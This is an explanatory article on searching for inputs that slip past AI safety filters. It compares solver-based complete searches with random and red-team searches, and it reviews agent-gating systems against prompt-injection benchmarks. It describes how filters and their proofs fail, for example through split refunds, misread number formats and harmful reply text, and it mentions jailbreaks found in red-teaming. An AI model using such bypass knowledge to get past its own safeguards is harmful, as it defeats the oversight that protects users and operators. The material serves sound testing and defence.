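# Complete and Stochastic Search for Inputs That Bypass Safety Filters

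## Safety filters, bypasses and the two kinds of search

A safety filter is a component of an AI system that passes or blocks a request, an output or a tool call, according to rules or a classifier. It can wrongly block something harmless, which annoys users, or pass something that the policy forbids, which is called a bypass. Testers can search for bypasses automatically in two ways. A complete search either finds a bypass or proves that a stated set of inputs contains none. A stochastic search tries inputs at random and reports any bypasses it finds. The two methods differ most when they find nothing, because only a complete search then proves that the set contains no bypass.

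### Where filters sit

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build on the company's language models, describes three kinds of automatic check. An input guardrail examines a request before the main model runs. An output guardrail examines the final answer before it leaves the system. A tool guardrail examines the arguments or results of a tool call, which the model makes to use other software, such as to cancel an order. In one example from the guide, a customer-support assistant should not do maths homework. A separate model reads each request and returns true if it is for help with maths homework and false otherwise. A result of true stops the run before the assistant starts.

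The guide also warns that in a chain of AI agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final output. Tool guardrails run only on the tools that developers attached them to. Even a flawless homework check therefore would not examine a request that one agent passes to the next.

Some filters run while the model is still answering. Anthropic notes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that a block can come before the model has produced any output or midstream. Filters are also rarely the only safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes classifiers as one layer alongside trained refusals and offline detection. An input that bypasses the filter may therefore not produce a harmful answer, since the model may still refuse.

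### Hand-written and learned filters

A hand-written filter uses conditions that people have stated explicitly, as word lists, patterns or access rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells one that checks AI agents' tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it intercepts traffic between agents and their tools and checks each request against a set of policies before allowing or denying access. The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Developers can also describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the Cedar text, but the result is still a short list of explicit conditions.

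AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a typical rule. A retailer's agent may apply a bulk discount if the customer has Platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal goods. The gateway blocks any request that no policy permits, a forbidding policy overrides a permitting one, and identical requests always get the same decision. A shop manager could understand the rule by reading it, and a program can translate it into a logical formula whose properties can be proved.

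A learned filter differs in that its decision function comes from fitting a model to labelled examples. One current example is the classifier that screens biology questions for Claude Fable 5, an advanced Anthropic model. When the classifier fires, the system falls back to a less capable model for that request. It fired far too often at launch, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the fix. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block, then created new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%.

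This case also has written rules, in the constitution, but the filter is the function that the classifier learned in training, and nobody can determine that function by reading the constitution. Anthropic therefore had to check the new classifier after training it, and reports that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. That qualifier is appropriate because nobody wrote the learned function down, whereas a Cedar rule is written explicitly and doesn't need it.

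Access rules and content detectors can share one checkpoint. In June 2026, AWS added content checks to the policy layer of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The checks look for sensitive data and for prompt injection, meaning hostile commands hidden in text that the model reads. A tool call may now have to pass both an access rule and a content detector.

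### What counts as a bypass

A bypass is an input x in a domain D for which

Forbidden(x) ∧ ¬Blocked(x)

holds: the policy forbids x, and the filter does not block it. The formula needs three inputs. The filter supplies Blocked. The specification, a formal statement of what counts as forbidden, supplies Forbidden. The domain D is the stated set of inputs over which the tester searches or makes a promise.

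An example from AWS's article on Cedar shows why all three are needed. A retailer's rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order contains a limited-edition product. Someone edits the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This loosens the rule, although the added condition makes it look stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount that the old version blocked.

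Whether that order is a bypass depends on the specification as well as the filter. If the shop wanted to relax the discount, the new rule works as intended. If the specification is "no bulk discount on any limited-edition order", then the 73-unit order is a bypass, and so is every other limited-edition order from 50 to 200 units. The domain also matters, because the edited rule grants no discount on orders of fewer than 50 units and so has no bypass among them.

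The specification must also be defined independently of the filter. If "forbidden" meant "whatever the filter blocks", the formula would be Blocked(x) ∧ ¬Blocked(x), which no input can satisfy, so no filter could have a bypass.

Writing a good specification is hard even for a narrow policy. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study the closely related problem of whether any prompt makes a language model disclose protected content. They fix the set of prompts, the decoding rule by which the model chooses its output, and a "leakage judge", a program that accepts exactly those outputs that count as leaks. Because the judge examines only the output, it also counts cases where the model repeats a secret that the user typed in. A tester who wants to exclude these cases must narrow the set of prompts. The formal model does not cover leaks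 disguised so that no efficient decoder can recover them. Even a rigorous guarantee about leaks therefore applies only to leaks as the judge defines them.

### What a solver takes in and returns

A complete search usually uses a SAT solver, which takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). The solver returns SAT, along with values that make the formula true, or UNSAT if no such values exist. For example, a ∧ ¬b is satisfiable, with a true and b false, but a ∧ ¬a is unsatisfiable because a can't be both true and false.

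Solvers generally take formulas in conjunctive normal form, which is a series of clauses joined by AND, where each clause consists of variables or negated variables joined by OR. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item in every clause true.

The retailer's rule fits this form with little effort. Let L stand for "the order contains a limited-edition product", F for "at least 50 units" and H for "more than 200 units". The specification forbids the discount whenever L is true. The edited filter grants it when F is true and L and H are not both true. A bypass is then any assignment that satisfies

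L ∧ F ∧ (¬L ∨ ¬H)

which already has the right form, with three clauses. The solver returns SAT with L and F true and H false, in other words a limited-edition order of 50 to 200 units. For the rule before the edit the formula is L ∧ F ∧ ¬L, and the answer is UNSAT. With a bypass formula, SAT is the bad news.

The translation omits the fact that every order of more than 200 units is also an order of at least 50. A SAT solver doesn't represent quantities, so whoever writes the formula must add the clause ¬H ∨ F to exclude assignments where H is true and F is false. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver extends a SAT solver to numbers, strings and other data types. It accepts "quantity ≥ 50" and "quantity > 200" directly, and it can return an actual order, such as 73 units, where a SAT solver would return three truth values.

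### Complete, stochastic and sound

A search is complete if, given enough time, it finds a bypass when the domain contains one and otherwise proves that none exists. The simplest complete search is to run the filter on every input in a small domain. A systematic solver achieves the same result without checking the inputs one at a time.

A stochastic search draws candidates at random, or mutates earlier ones, and runs the filter on each. *Incomplete Algorithms* (Kautz, Sabharwal and Selman, 2008) describes the corresponding methods for logical formulas. Such a method typically runs up to a preset limit and then produces a solution or reports failure, but it never declares a formula unsatisfiable. More engineering would not change this, because random trials cannot rule out inputs that were never tried.

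Red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail, shares this limit even when people with good hunches choose the candidates. Red-teamers also often don't fix a specification and a domain beforehand, which makes it hard to interpret a search that finds no failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises and the research literature, and found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the practice. In some exercises, testers with limited time kept returning to the same area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

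Soundness is a separate property of proof methods. A sound method never declares a domain free of bypasses when it contains one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "cannot tell" is sound. The notion is useful because a sound method may leave some questions unanswered and still be fully trustworthy on those it answers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for neural networks. Exact solvers become too slow for deep language models. Methods that replace the network with simpler bounds can handle larger networks, but the bounds can become too loose to prove anything of interest.

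### How a search can end

A witness is a concrete bypass that anyone can check by running the filter on it and comparing the result with the specification. They don't need to trust the search or know how it worked. If the system makes random choices, the witness has to include them. Feng and Stiller's witnesses therefore consist of a prompt and the random bits of the run in which the leak occurred.

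A certificate is a checkable proof that the domain contains no bypass. An answer of UNSAT is not enough, because a faulty solver can print it too. Random testing in 2010 found bugs in nearly all the SAT solvers of the day. *Verified Proof Checking*, from CakeML, a project that builds proof checkers, describes the general pattern, in which the solver outputs evidence along with its answer and an independent program checks that evidence. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* now requires all main-track participants to output proofs of unsatisfiability for separate checkers to verify. A proof checker can confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula matches the filter that is actually running, with its real settings and in its real place in the system.

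A search for bypasses can end in four ways.

| End of the search | Search that can end this way | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|
| A witness | Complete or stochastic | The filter has at least one bypass in the domain. How many others there are remains open. |
| A certificate | Complete, or another sound proof method | The domain contains no bypass, for this filter and this specification. |
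| A timeout | Complete | Neither that a bypass exists nor that none does. |
| A finished sample with nothing found | Stochastic | None of the inputs tried is a bypass. With a known sampling method, the tester can add a statistical estimate of how common bypasses are. |

The timeout is the easiest result to misreport as strong evidence. A solver that times out after a week without finding a bypass may provide weaker evidence than a modest random sample, because the sample at least comes with a list of inputs that the filter handled correctly.

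One test campaign can also prove that filters fail in one way while leaving open whether they fail in another. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against a newer set of learned filters. The testers discovered one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, the company's term for an attack strategy that works consistently across many queries. The vulnerability proves that the filters can fail. The attempts were only a sample of possible attacks, so they don't prove that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic says only that no tester has discovered one "yet". Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". An earlier generation of the same filters had also held up well until participants in a bug bounty found a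 universal jailbreak.

Behind all this is an asymmetry in the logic. "A bypass exists" is a claim about some input in D, and one input proves it. "No bypass exists" is a claim about every input:

for all x in D, Forbidden(x) → Blocked(x)

and domains of text are enormous. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10³⁰ different sequences of ten words. Even a simple domain can hide its bypasses well. Among limited-edition orders of one to a million units, the retailer's edited rule has just 151 bypasses, and a thousand random draws would miss all of them about 86% of the time. A solver does not have this difficulty, because it works on the rule instead of on the orders. The contradiction between L and ¬L in the unedited rule disposed of every limited-edition order at once, of whatever size. A certificate over a large domain depends on structure of that sort, and Feng and Stiller prove that in the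 general case certification is computationally hard.

For the retailer, "complete" has a clear meaning because the rule and the specification are both explicit and the search covers every order. The meaning is less clear for a learned filter, whose rule comes from data. Kezins and colleagues point out that harmful behaviour has no natural specification over text, so they construct one from samples. They record how a trained classifier internally represents 10,000 known harmful prompts, draw boxes around those points, and determine exactly whether the classifier flags everything inside. The verdict is SAT or UNSAT, as with the discount. But nobody can turn an offending point inside a box back into a prompt, so a SAT answer does not provide a witness that anyone could run. A kind of harm that is missing from the samples gets no box and no verdict. The search is therefore complete over the boxes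 around the collected examples, but not over all the requests that people may send.

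## Solver proofs about hand-written rules

A small hand-written filter shows how a solver searches for bypasses. An online shop places a gate in front of its AI agent's refund tool. For each refund, the gate sees five facts, each true or false:

- L: the total is over the limit
- M: a manager approved the refund
- S: the shop pays the refund in several parts
- N: the account is new
- V: the customer has verified their identity

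The shop's policy forbids refunds over the limit without a manager's approval, so the specification is L ∧ ¬M. The gate has two rules. Rule 1 blocks L ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬S, a large unapproved refund paid all at once. Rule 2 blocks N ∧ ¬V, any refund to a new account whose owner has not verified their identity. The domain is the 32 possible combinations of these five facts.

### From rules to clauses

A bypass has to escape every rule, so the translation negates each one. A refund escapes rule 1 if at least one of the rule's conditions fails, meaning that the total is within the limit, or a manager approved, or the shop pays in several parts. In symbols this is ¬L ∨ M ∨ S, which is already a clause. Rule 2 becomes ¬N ∨ V in the same way. Together with the specification, that makes four clauses:

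1. L
2. ¬M
3. ¬L ∨ M ∨ S
4. ¬N ∨ V

Each rule of the form "block if all of these hold" becomes a single clause, so a filter with a thousand such rules yields a thousand clauses, plus those for the specification. Rules with nested conditions need auxiliary variables, but the formula still grows in proportion to the rules.

### Propagation, guessing and learning

If only one item in a clause can still be true, the solver has to make it true. Clauses 1 and 2 have one item each, so L is true and M is false. That makes ¬L and M false in clause 3, so S must be true. This repeated step is called unit propagation, and here it settles three of the five facts without guessing.

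Only clause 4 remains, and three of the four combinations of N and V satisfy it. The policy forbids eight of the 32 cases, and the gate treats them as follows:

| S | N | V | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | either | either | 4 | Rule 1 blocks |
| true | true | false | 1 | Rule 2 blocks |
| true | true | true | 1 | Bypass |
| true | false | true | 1 | Bypass |
| true | false | false | 1 | Bypass |

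All three bypasses are large unapproved refunds paid in several parts. A solver stops at the first one it finds, since one is enough to prove that a bypass exists. A tester who wants the full list can add a clause that excludes that bypass, run the solver again, and repeat until it returns UNSAT.

Suppose the shop now adds a rule that blocks S ∧ L ∧ ¬M. This adds the clause ¬S ∨ ¬L ∨ M. Propagation forces L, ¬M and S as before, which makes every item in the new clause false. The solver made no guesses it could undo, so the answer is UNSAT. The proof doesn't use N or V, and it covers all eight forbidden cases at once.

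Propagation alone often isn't enough. Suppose the shop had instead patched the three bypasses one at a time, as people often do with bug reports. Each patch blocks one exact combination, so the formula gets three longer clauses:

5. ¬L ∨ M ∨ ¬S ∨ ¬N ∨ ¬V
6. ¬L ∨ M ∨ ¬S ∨ N ∨ ¬V
7. ¬L ∨ M ∨ ¬S ∨ N ∨ V

Once propagation has set L, M and S, clauses 4 to 7 shrink to ¬N ∨ V, ¬N ∨ ¬V, N ∨ ¬V and N ∨ V. Each still has two unassigned variables, so the solver has to guess. It tries N true. Clause 4 then forces V to be true, which makes clause 5 false. The solver backtracks and tries N false. Clause 6 then forces V to be false, which makes clause 7 false. Both values of N fail, so the answer is UNSAT. This combination of propagation, guessing and backtracking is the DPLL algorithm, which is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland and dates from the early 1960s. It is complete because it reports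 UNSAT only after both values of each guessed variable have failed.

DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed, which can waste a lot of time. If the gate also has rules about ten unrelated facts, such as the currency or the delivery method, and the solver guesses those first, every combination leads to the same dead end over N and V. DPLL may rediscover that dead end up to 1,024 times.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from 1996, avoids this by tracing each conflict to its causes. The guess that N is true failed because of clauses 4 and 5 and the forced values of L, M and S. The ten other facts did not contribute to the conflict. The solver therefore adds the clause ¬N, jumps back past all ten guesses and propagates again. Clause 6 forces V to be false, clause 7 fails, and the search ends after two conflicts. Every learned clause follows from the earlier ones, so learning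 never adds or removes a solution. Some formulas still take exponential time, but CDCL made solvers practical for many large ones.

### Numbers and text

So far L has been a simple Boolean variable, but a real rule compares an amount with a limit. Suppose the policy forbids unapproved refunds of more than 500 euros, and the rule blocks unapproved refunds of 501 euros or more. A SAT solver represents "total > 500" and "total ≥ 501" as unrelated variables, P and Q, so it treats the bypass formula P ∧ ¬Q as satisfiable.

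An SMT solver passes this candidate answer to a separate arithmetic procedure, which checks whether any amount is above 500 and below 501. If refunds are always in whole euros, no such amount exists, and the procedure returns the clause ¬P ∨ Q. With that clause added, the SAT solver returns UNSAT. If refunds can include cents, the procedure returns a witness such as 500.50. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes this architecture as CDCL(T), where T is the theory, such as arithmetic, that supplies the extra clauses. Other procedures handle text, including its length and whether it matches a pattern.

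The solver's result for the 501-euro rule therefore depends on whether the person who wrote the formula declared the total as a whole number. If the declaration is wrong, the solver can prove that no bypass exists when one does.

### Checking UNSAT without trusting the solver

A proof of an UNSAT answer lists new clauses that each follow from earlier ones, and it ends with the empty clause. The empty clause contains no items, so nothing can make it true. In a format called LRAT, each new clause comes with the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. For the gate with three separate patches, the proof has just two lines:

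8. ¬N, from clauses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5
9. The empty clause, from clauses 1, 2, 3, 8, 6 and 7

Line 8 states ¬N. To check it, a program assumes N and reads the listed clauses in order. Clause 1 gives L, clause 2 gives ¬M, clause 3 gives S, clause 4 gives V, and clause 5 is then false. The assumption fails, so ¬N holds. For line 9, the first three clauses again give L, ¬M and S, clause 8 gives ¬N, clause 6 gives ¬V, and clause 7 is then false. The program never has to guess, so it can be far simpler than a solver, and it is small enough to be proved correct.

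Philipp's project built such checkers for several kinds of solver, treating every solver as untrusted. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, while a person set the goals and reviewed the specifications. Most proof formats got two checkers. The proof assistant Isabelle generated one from a theory with a soundness proof. The other, written in Rust and verified with the tool Verus, was faster.

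Verus relies on answers from the SMT solver z3, so Philipp had the new checkers certify those as well. All 3,726 queries that Verus generated for 20 Rust packages passed. The packages were the project's own examples and checkers, and Philipp notes that the result doesn't predict coverage of other people's code.

The work also found errors in established tools. One proof checker, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it mistakes variable 10, written as 010, for variable 8. This led it to accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Another checker accepted an empty clause without justification. Clasp, a solver for logic programs, reported that a program with two solutions had none, and z3 gave wrong answers in its theory of finite sets. In a bypass search, any of these errors could lead to a report that no bypass exists when one does.

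A solver can also produce a valid proof about the wrong formula. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw a temporary assumption. Sundance then produced a correct proof about a formula that still included the assumption, and the verified LRAT checker accepted it. The checker can catch this error by reading the original problem itself and confirming that the proof starts from there.

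Philipp's certificates do not yet cover queries about strings, so with these tools a reader would still have to trust the solver's UNSAT answer about a rule that matches text patterns. Philipp also planted defects to test the project's own safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false LRAT proof, but the tools used to check the AI agents' work had six gaps, which he then fixed.

### Sanitizers and cloud permissions

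Engineers were applying solvers to security rules well before AI agents existed. In 2011, a team that included Microsoft researchers published BEK, a small language for writing web sanitizers, which are functions that clean up text before a website displays it. BEK translates each sanitizer into an automaton that reads text one character at a time, and a solver handles the conditions on characters. The analysis can determine whether applying a sanitizer twice changes the result, whether the order of two sanitizers matters, and whether any input can produce an output that a stated pattern forbids. The last check is a search for bypasses, and it covers strings of every length. However, programmers have to write the sanitizer in a restricted language that the analysis can handle.

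AWS applied a similar idea to cloud permissions with Zelkova, which it described in 2018. Zelkova translates access policies into SMT formulas and checks whether one policy allows any request that another does not. For instance, a customer can compare a storage policy with a rule against public access to learn whether the policy would allow any public request. Cedar, the language of the retailer's discount rule, also has such an analyzer. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) mentions a system by Mondl and colleagues in which a language model drafts Cedar policies and the analyzer looks for ones that conflict or have no effect.

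A comparison of two policies can use the old one as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate definition of "forbidden" to find out whether an edit loosened the rules. But the comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions share.

### Gates for AI agents

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of comparison to AI agents while they work. A policy lists which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and a gate blocks everything else. The policy changes during a task. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list calls for a summary on Slack, so the policy expands to allow the tools the agent needs. After the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy can shrink again to allow messages only to that account.

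A language model proposes each change to the policy, and z3 then searches for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If z3 returns UNSAT, the change only removes permissions, and it takes effect immediately. If z3 finds such a call, a person or a preset rule must approve the change. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, even if something the language model reads has misled it.

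This proof covers only changes to the policy. The language model writes the first policy from the user's request, and Progent doesn't prove that this policy is right. Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in an agent's data, and the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, they had set the gate to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts can't have stopped any attacks. The result reflects how well the language model writes policies. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

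*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on the language model to filter out hostile instructions. The objection seems aimed at an earlier version that lacked the solver check. It still applies to the current version if approval is automatic, but much less if someone reviews the expansions. Reviewing them may be feasible, since Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

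In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with a contract of preconditions and postconditions. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold before the function runs, the postconditions hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the language model tries again using the verifier's counterexample or error trace.

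A language model writes both the code and the contract, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the contract. When no user is available, the system picks the most plausible interpretation of any ambiguity. A language model also extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data at run time, and the proof does not cover that step.

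The proof made little visible difference in VeriGuard's tests. On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on AI agents, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time with no defence and about 10% of the time with the first draft of the policy. Validation and testing then reduced the rate to zero before the formal proof began. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer tasks with it.

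On another benchmark, which tests whether web agents follow access rules, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions. A few got past a policy that had gone through formal verification, but a proof about the code also covers inputs that are not in the benchmark.

Yu, Kim and Choi's NOMOS uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy, then runs simple checks, without solvers or proofs, on whether each rule can work. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. The checks repaired that rule by exempting the login tools. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had structural defects, and only ten rules remained after the system had also merged duplicates and discarded unstable candidates.

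These checks show that a rule can function, but not that it matches the policy's meaning. They also examine most problems one rule at a time, so two rules that block each other's enabling tools can both pass. NOMOS replays old conversations to catch rules that work but do the wrong thing. For a telecoms company, the language model had reversed a policy and prohibited payment requests exactly when a bill was overdue. The replay showed that this rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

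With the final rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. Lightweight checks thus achieved much of the practical benefit, but they provide no certificate, and 40 violations still got through in the retail tests.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its gate, the program that applies the rules, is correct. The gate is written in Lean 4, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. As with Cedar, a tool call needs a permit and must not fall under any prohibition. In LEANGUARD, all requirements must also hold and every check must run without error. Rules can also refer to the past, such as requiring that the agent has already read an order before changing it. A separate definition in temporal logic, a logic of events over time, gives the meaning of each rule.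 The proof shows that the gate's decision matches that definition for every policy and every history.

This rules out a class of bugs in the gate, but it does not show that the rules are the right ones. A language model drafted them from written policies, and people corrected them. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, while guarded agents carried out none. The zero is expected from the theorem, since the same Lean rules define what counts as a violation in this comparison.

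Sankar and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge whether agents broke the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% when the gate was in place and gave the agent feedback. The team reviewed the remaining flagged cases and found that some were errors by the judge, some involved requirements nobody had formalised, and some came from false records of customer consent.

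### Where the proofs stop

A certificate about a filter can be correct while the system does something its owners would have forbidden. The most basic cause is a wrong specification. If a customer asks for two refunds, each just under the limit, L is false both times. The repaired refund gate allows both, and its certificate is still valid because the policy only limits the size of a single refund. A rule that adds up a customer's recent refunds would close this gap, but someone has to think of adding it.

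Yu, Kim and Choi found a comparable problem when they ran Progent on banking tasks. Attacks still succeeded in 5.6% of cases, down from 46.5% with no defence. Twelve of the 16 remaining successes came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient. The language model derives its policy from the user's request, so no solver could have supplied the missing name. The exact rates deserve some caution because the comparison comes from the makers of a rival system and covers only 16 tasks.

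The domain can also omit inputs that matter, such as calls to a second tool that issues store credit. LEANGUARD's guarantee explicitly assumes that every consequential tool call passes through the gate. It doesn't cover what the agent writes to users. Attacks that did harm through the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% without the gate. Progent also excludes text outputs, as well as attacks that use only permitted actions, such as tricking a shopping agent into favouring one seller's product over other valid options.

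Finally, the code that extracts the facts may misread a request. In German notation, "1.200 euros" means twelve hundred euros. If the shop's software reads this as one euro and twenty cents, it sets L to false and the gate allows the refund. The solver's proof takes the value of L as given, so it cannot rule out this error. The risk is greater when a language model or a trained classifier supplies the fact, since nobody can state exactly when it will be wrong.

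Even Philipp's project had a bug like this. Two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently, so the system certified a false claim. The AI agents' own tests had passed, but an independent reviewer found the problem by constructing a counterexample.

The designers' main reply is to put the gate on tool calls instead of free text. A tool call has a name and typed arguments, such as an order number and an amount, so the gate doesn't need to interpret prose. Shi and colleagues add that all of an agent's external effects happen through tools. This is a strong reply for refunds, bookings and payments, where the action causes the harm, but it does little for a medical assistant whose advice is itself dangerous.

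Designers also restrict where facts can come from. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. LEANGUARD takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log of events, and it requires a confirmation that matches the exact action and works only once. It also refuses a call if the evidence is missing or malformed. However, the proof does not cover the step that turns an ordinary conversation into a record of consent. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model did this step and produced the false consent records.

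Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the test setup gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. How much usefulness an agent loses depends heavily on the type of work. In the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

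## Sampling-based red-teaming and what an empty result shows

Sampling tests the whole deployed system by its outputs, so it can catch mistakes that a proof about the rules doesn't cover. A few test refunds in German notation, for example, would probably reveal that the shop's software misreads "1.200 euros". The tester needs only a way to send requests and a judge, either a person or a program, to decide whether each outcome broke the policy. Sampling doesn't require the filter's code or a formula for what is forbidden, and it works on filters too large or complicated for any solver. Its results are harder to interpret when the search finds nothing.

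### Propose, score, keep

Stochastic searches repeat a loop. They propose an input, score the result and keep something for the next round.

| Method | What it proposes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Random inputs from a fixed source, such as a log of past requests | Only the bypasses |
| Local search | A small change to the current input | The changed input, usually if it scores at least as well |
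| Evolutionary search | Variations on several earlier inputs | The best-scoring or most unusual inputs |
| Trained generator | Inputs written by a language model | Adjustments to the model that make high-scoring inputs more likely |

All of these except independent draws depend on a useful score. If the tester only learns whether the filter passed or blocked an input, nearly every candidate scores the same, and the scores don't indicate which ones came close. Testers therefore prefer a graded score, such as a classifier's confidence.

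*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained generator that tests filters for financial services. In each round, the generator writes 12 candidates for each of four goals. The system under test responds, and a judge, often another language model, rates each response from 0 (policy broken) to 1 (fully compliant). A rating below 0.25 counts as a break, and the generator's reward is one minus the rating.

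The training step compares each candidate with the others for the same goal, then makes the generator more likely to write text like the higher-rated ones. If all the candidates for a goal get nearly the same rating, the comparison is useless and the trainer drops that group. Each run lasted 50 rounds and produced up to 2,400 candidates.

### GSAT and WalkSAT

Local search is easiest to follow on a logical formula, where the score is simply the number of clauses that fail. Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced an algorithm called GSAT, which works as follows:

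1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If every clause holds, stop and return the values.
3. Otherwise, flip the variable that leaves the fewest failing clauses, and return to step 2. Break ties at random.
4. After a preset number of flips, start again from new random values.
5. After a preset number of restarts, report "no satisfying assignment found".

*An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing* (Selman and Kautz, 1993) suggests a rough guide of ten flips per variable before each restart.

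The original two-rule refund gate illustrates the steps. Its bypass formula has four clauses: L, ¬M, ¬L ∨ M ∨ S, and ¬N ∨ V. Suppose the random start makes L, M and N true and S and V false. This represents a large, manager-approved refund paid all at once to a new, unverified account. Two clauses fail, ¬M and ¬N ∨ V. Flipping M would repair ¬M but break ¬L ∨ M ∨ S. Flipping N or V would repair ¬N ∨ V and break nothing, so GSAT flips one of them, say V.

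Now only ¬M fails, and flipping any one variable still leaves one clause failing. Flipping M fixes ¬M but breaks the third clause. GSAT picks among M, S and N at random. If it picks M or S, flipping the other next satisfies every clause. If it picks N, the flip brings it no closer. The search eventually reaches one of the gate's three bypasses.

Researchers call such stretches of equal scores plateaus. Selman and Kautz tracked GSAT on a random formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses. The number of failing clauses dropped steadily for only about the first 5% of the search, and GSAT spent most of the remaining time moving along plateaus.

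WalkSAT, a successor to GSAT, wanders less because it first picks a failing clause at random and then flips a variable in that clause. Any solution must satisfy the clause, so at least one of its variables currently has the wrong value. In a clause with k variables, a random choice therefore has at least a 1/k chance of correcting a wrong value. *Walksat in the 2004 SAT Competition* (Kautz, Selman and McAllester, 2004) describes the standard version, which first looks for a variable in the clause that it can flip without breaking any other clause. If there is none, it flips a random variable from the clause with a fixed probability, and otherwise flips the one that breaks the fewest clauses.

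On the refund gate's plateau, WalkSAT needs just two flips. The only failing clause is ¬M, so WalkSAT has to flip M. The third clause then fails, and S is the only variable in it that WalkSAT can flip without breaking another clause.

Hoos (1999), in *On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT*, proved that plain GSAT can get stuck forever. His example has five variables and ten clauses, and eight of its 32 assignments are solutions. From eight of the other assignments, GSAT keeps flipping the same three variables and never reaches a solution. The search can escape by restarting from a different assignment or by occasionally making a random flip even if it worsens the score. Hoos also proved that if each step has at least some fixed chance of flipping a random variable from a failing clause, the probability of finding a solution, if one exists, approaches one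 as the search continues.

That probability never reaches one, and the guaranteed rate of approach is extremely slow. For the refund gate, with half of the steps random, Hoos's formula guarantees a 95% chance of success only after about 120 million flips, although the gate has just 32 possible cases. Real searches are far faster than this worst-case bound, but without knowing how much faster, a tester can't calculate how strong the evidence from a failed run is that no bypass exists.

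If the shop repairs the gate, the formula has no solution. GSAT and WalkSAT then run until they reach their limits and print the same message as when they miss an existing solution. Unlike a CDCL solver, they learn no clauses, so extra flips cannot prove that no solution exists.

Selman and Kautz give an example of a misleading failure. They ran GSAT on a graph-colouring formula with 200 variables, and it found no solution in 1,000 tries of 1,000 flips each. When they gave extra weight to clauses that kept failing, 80 of 1,000 tries succeeded. Kautz and colleagues entered WalkSAT in the 2004 competition without restarts and warned that its negative results were "not conclusive".

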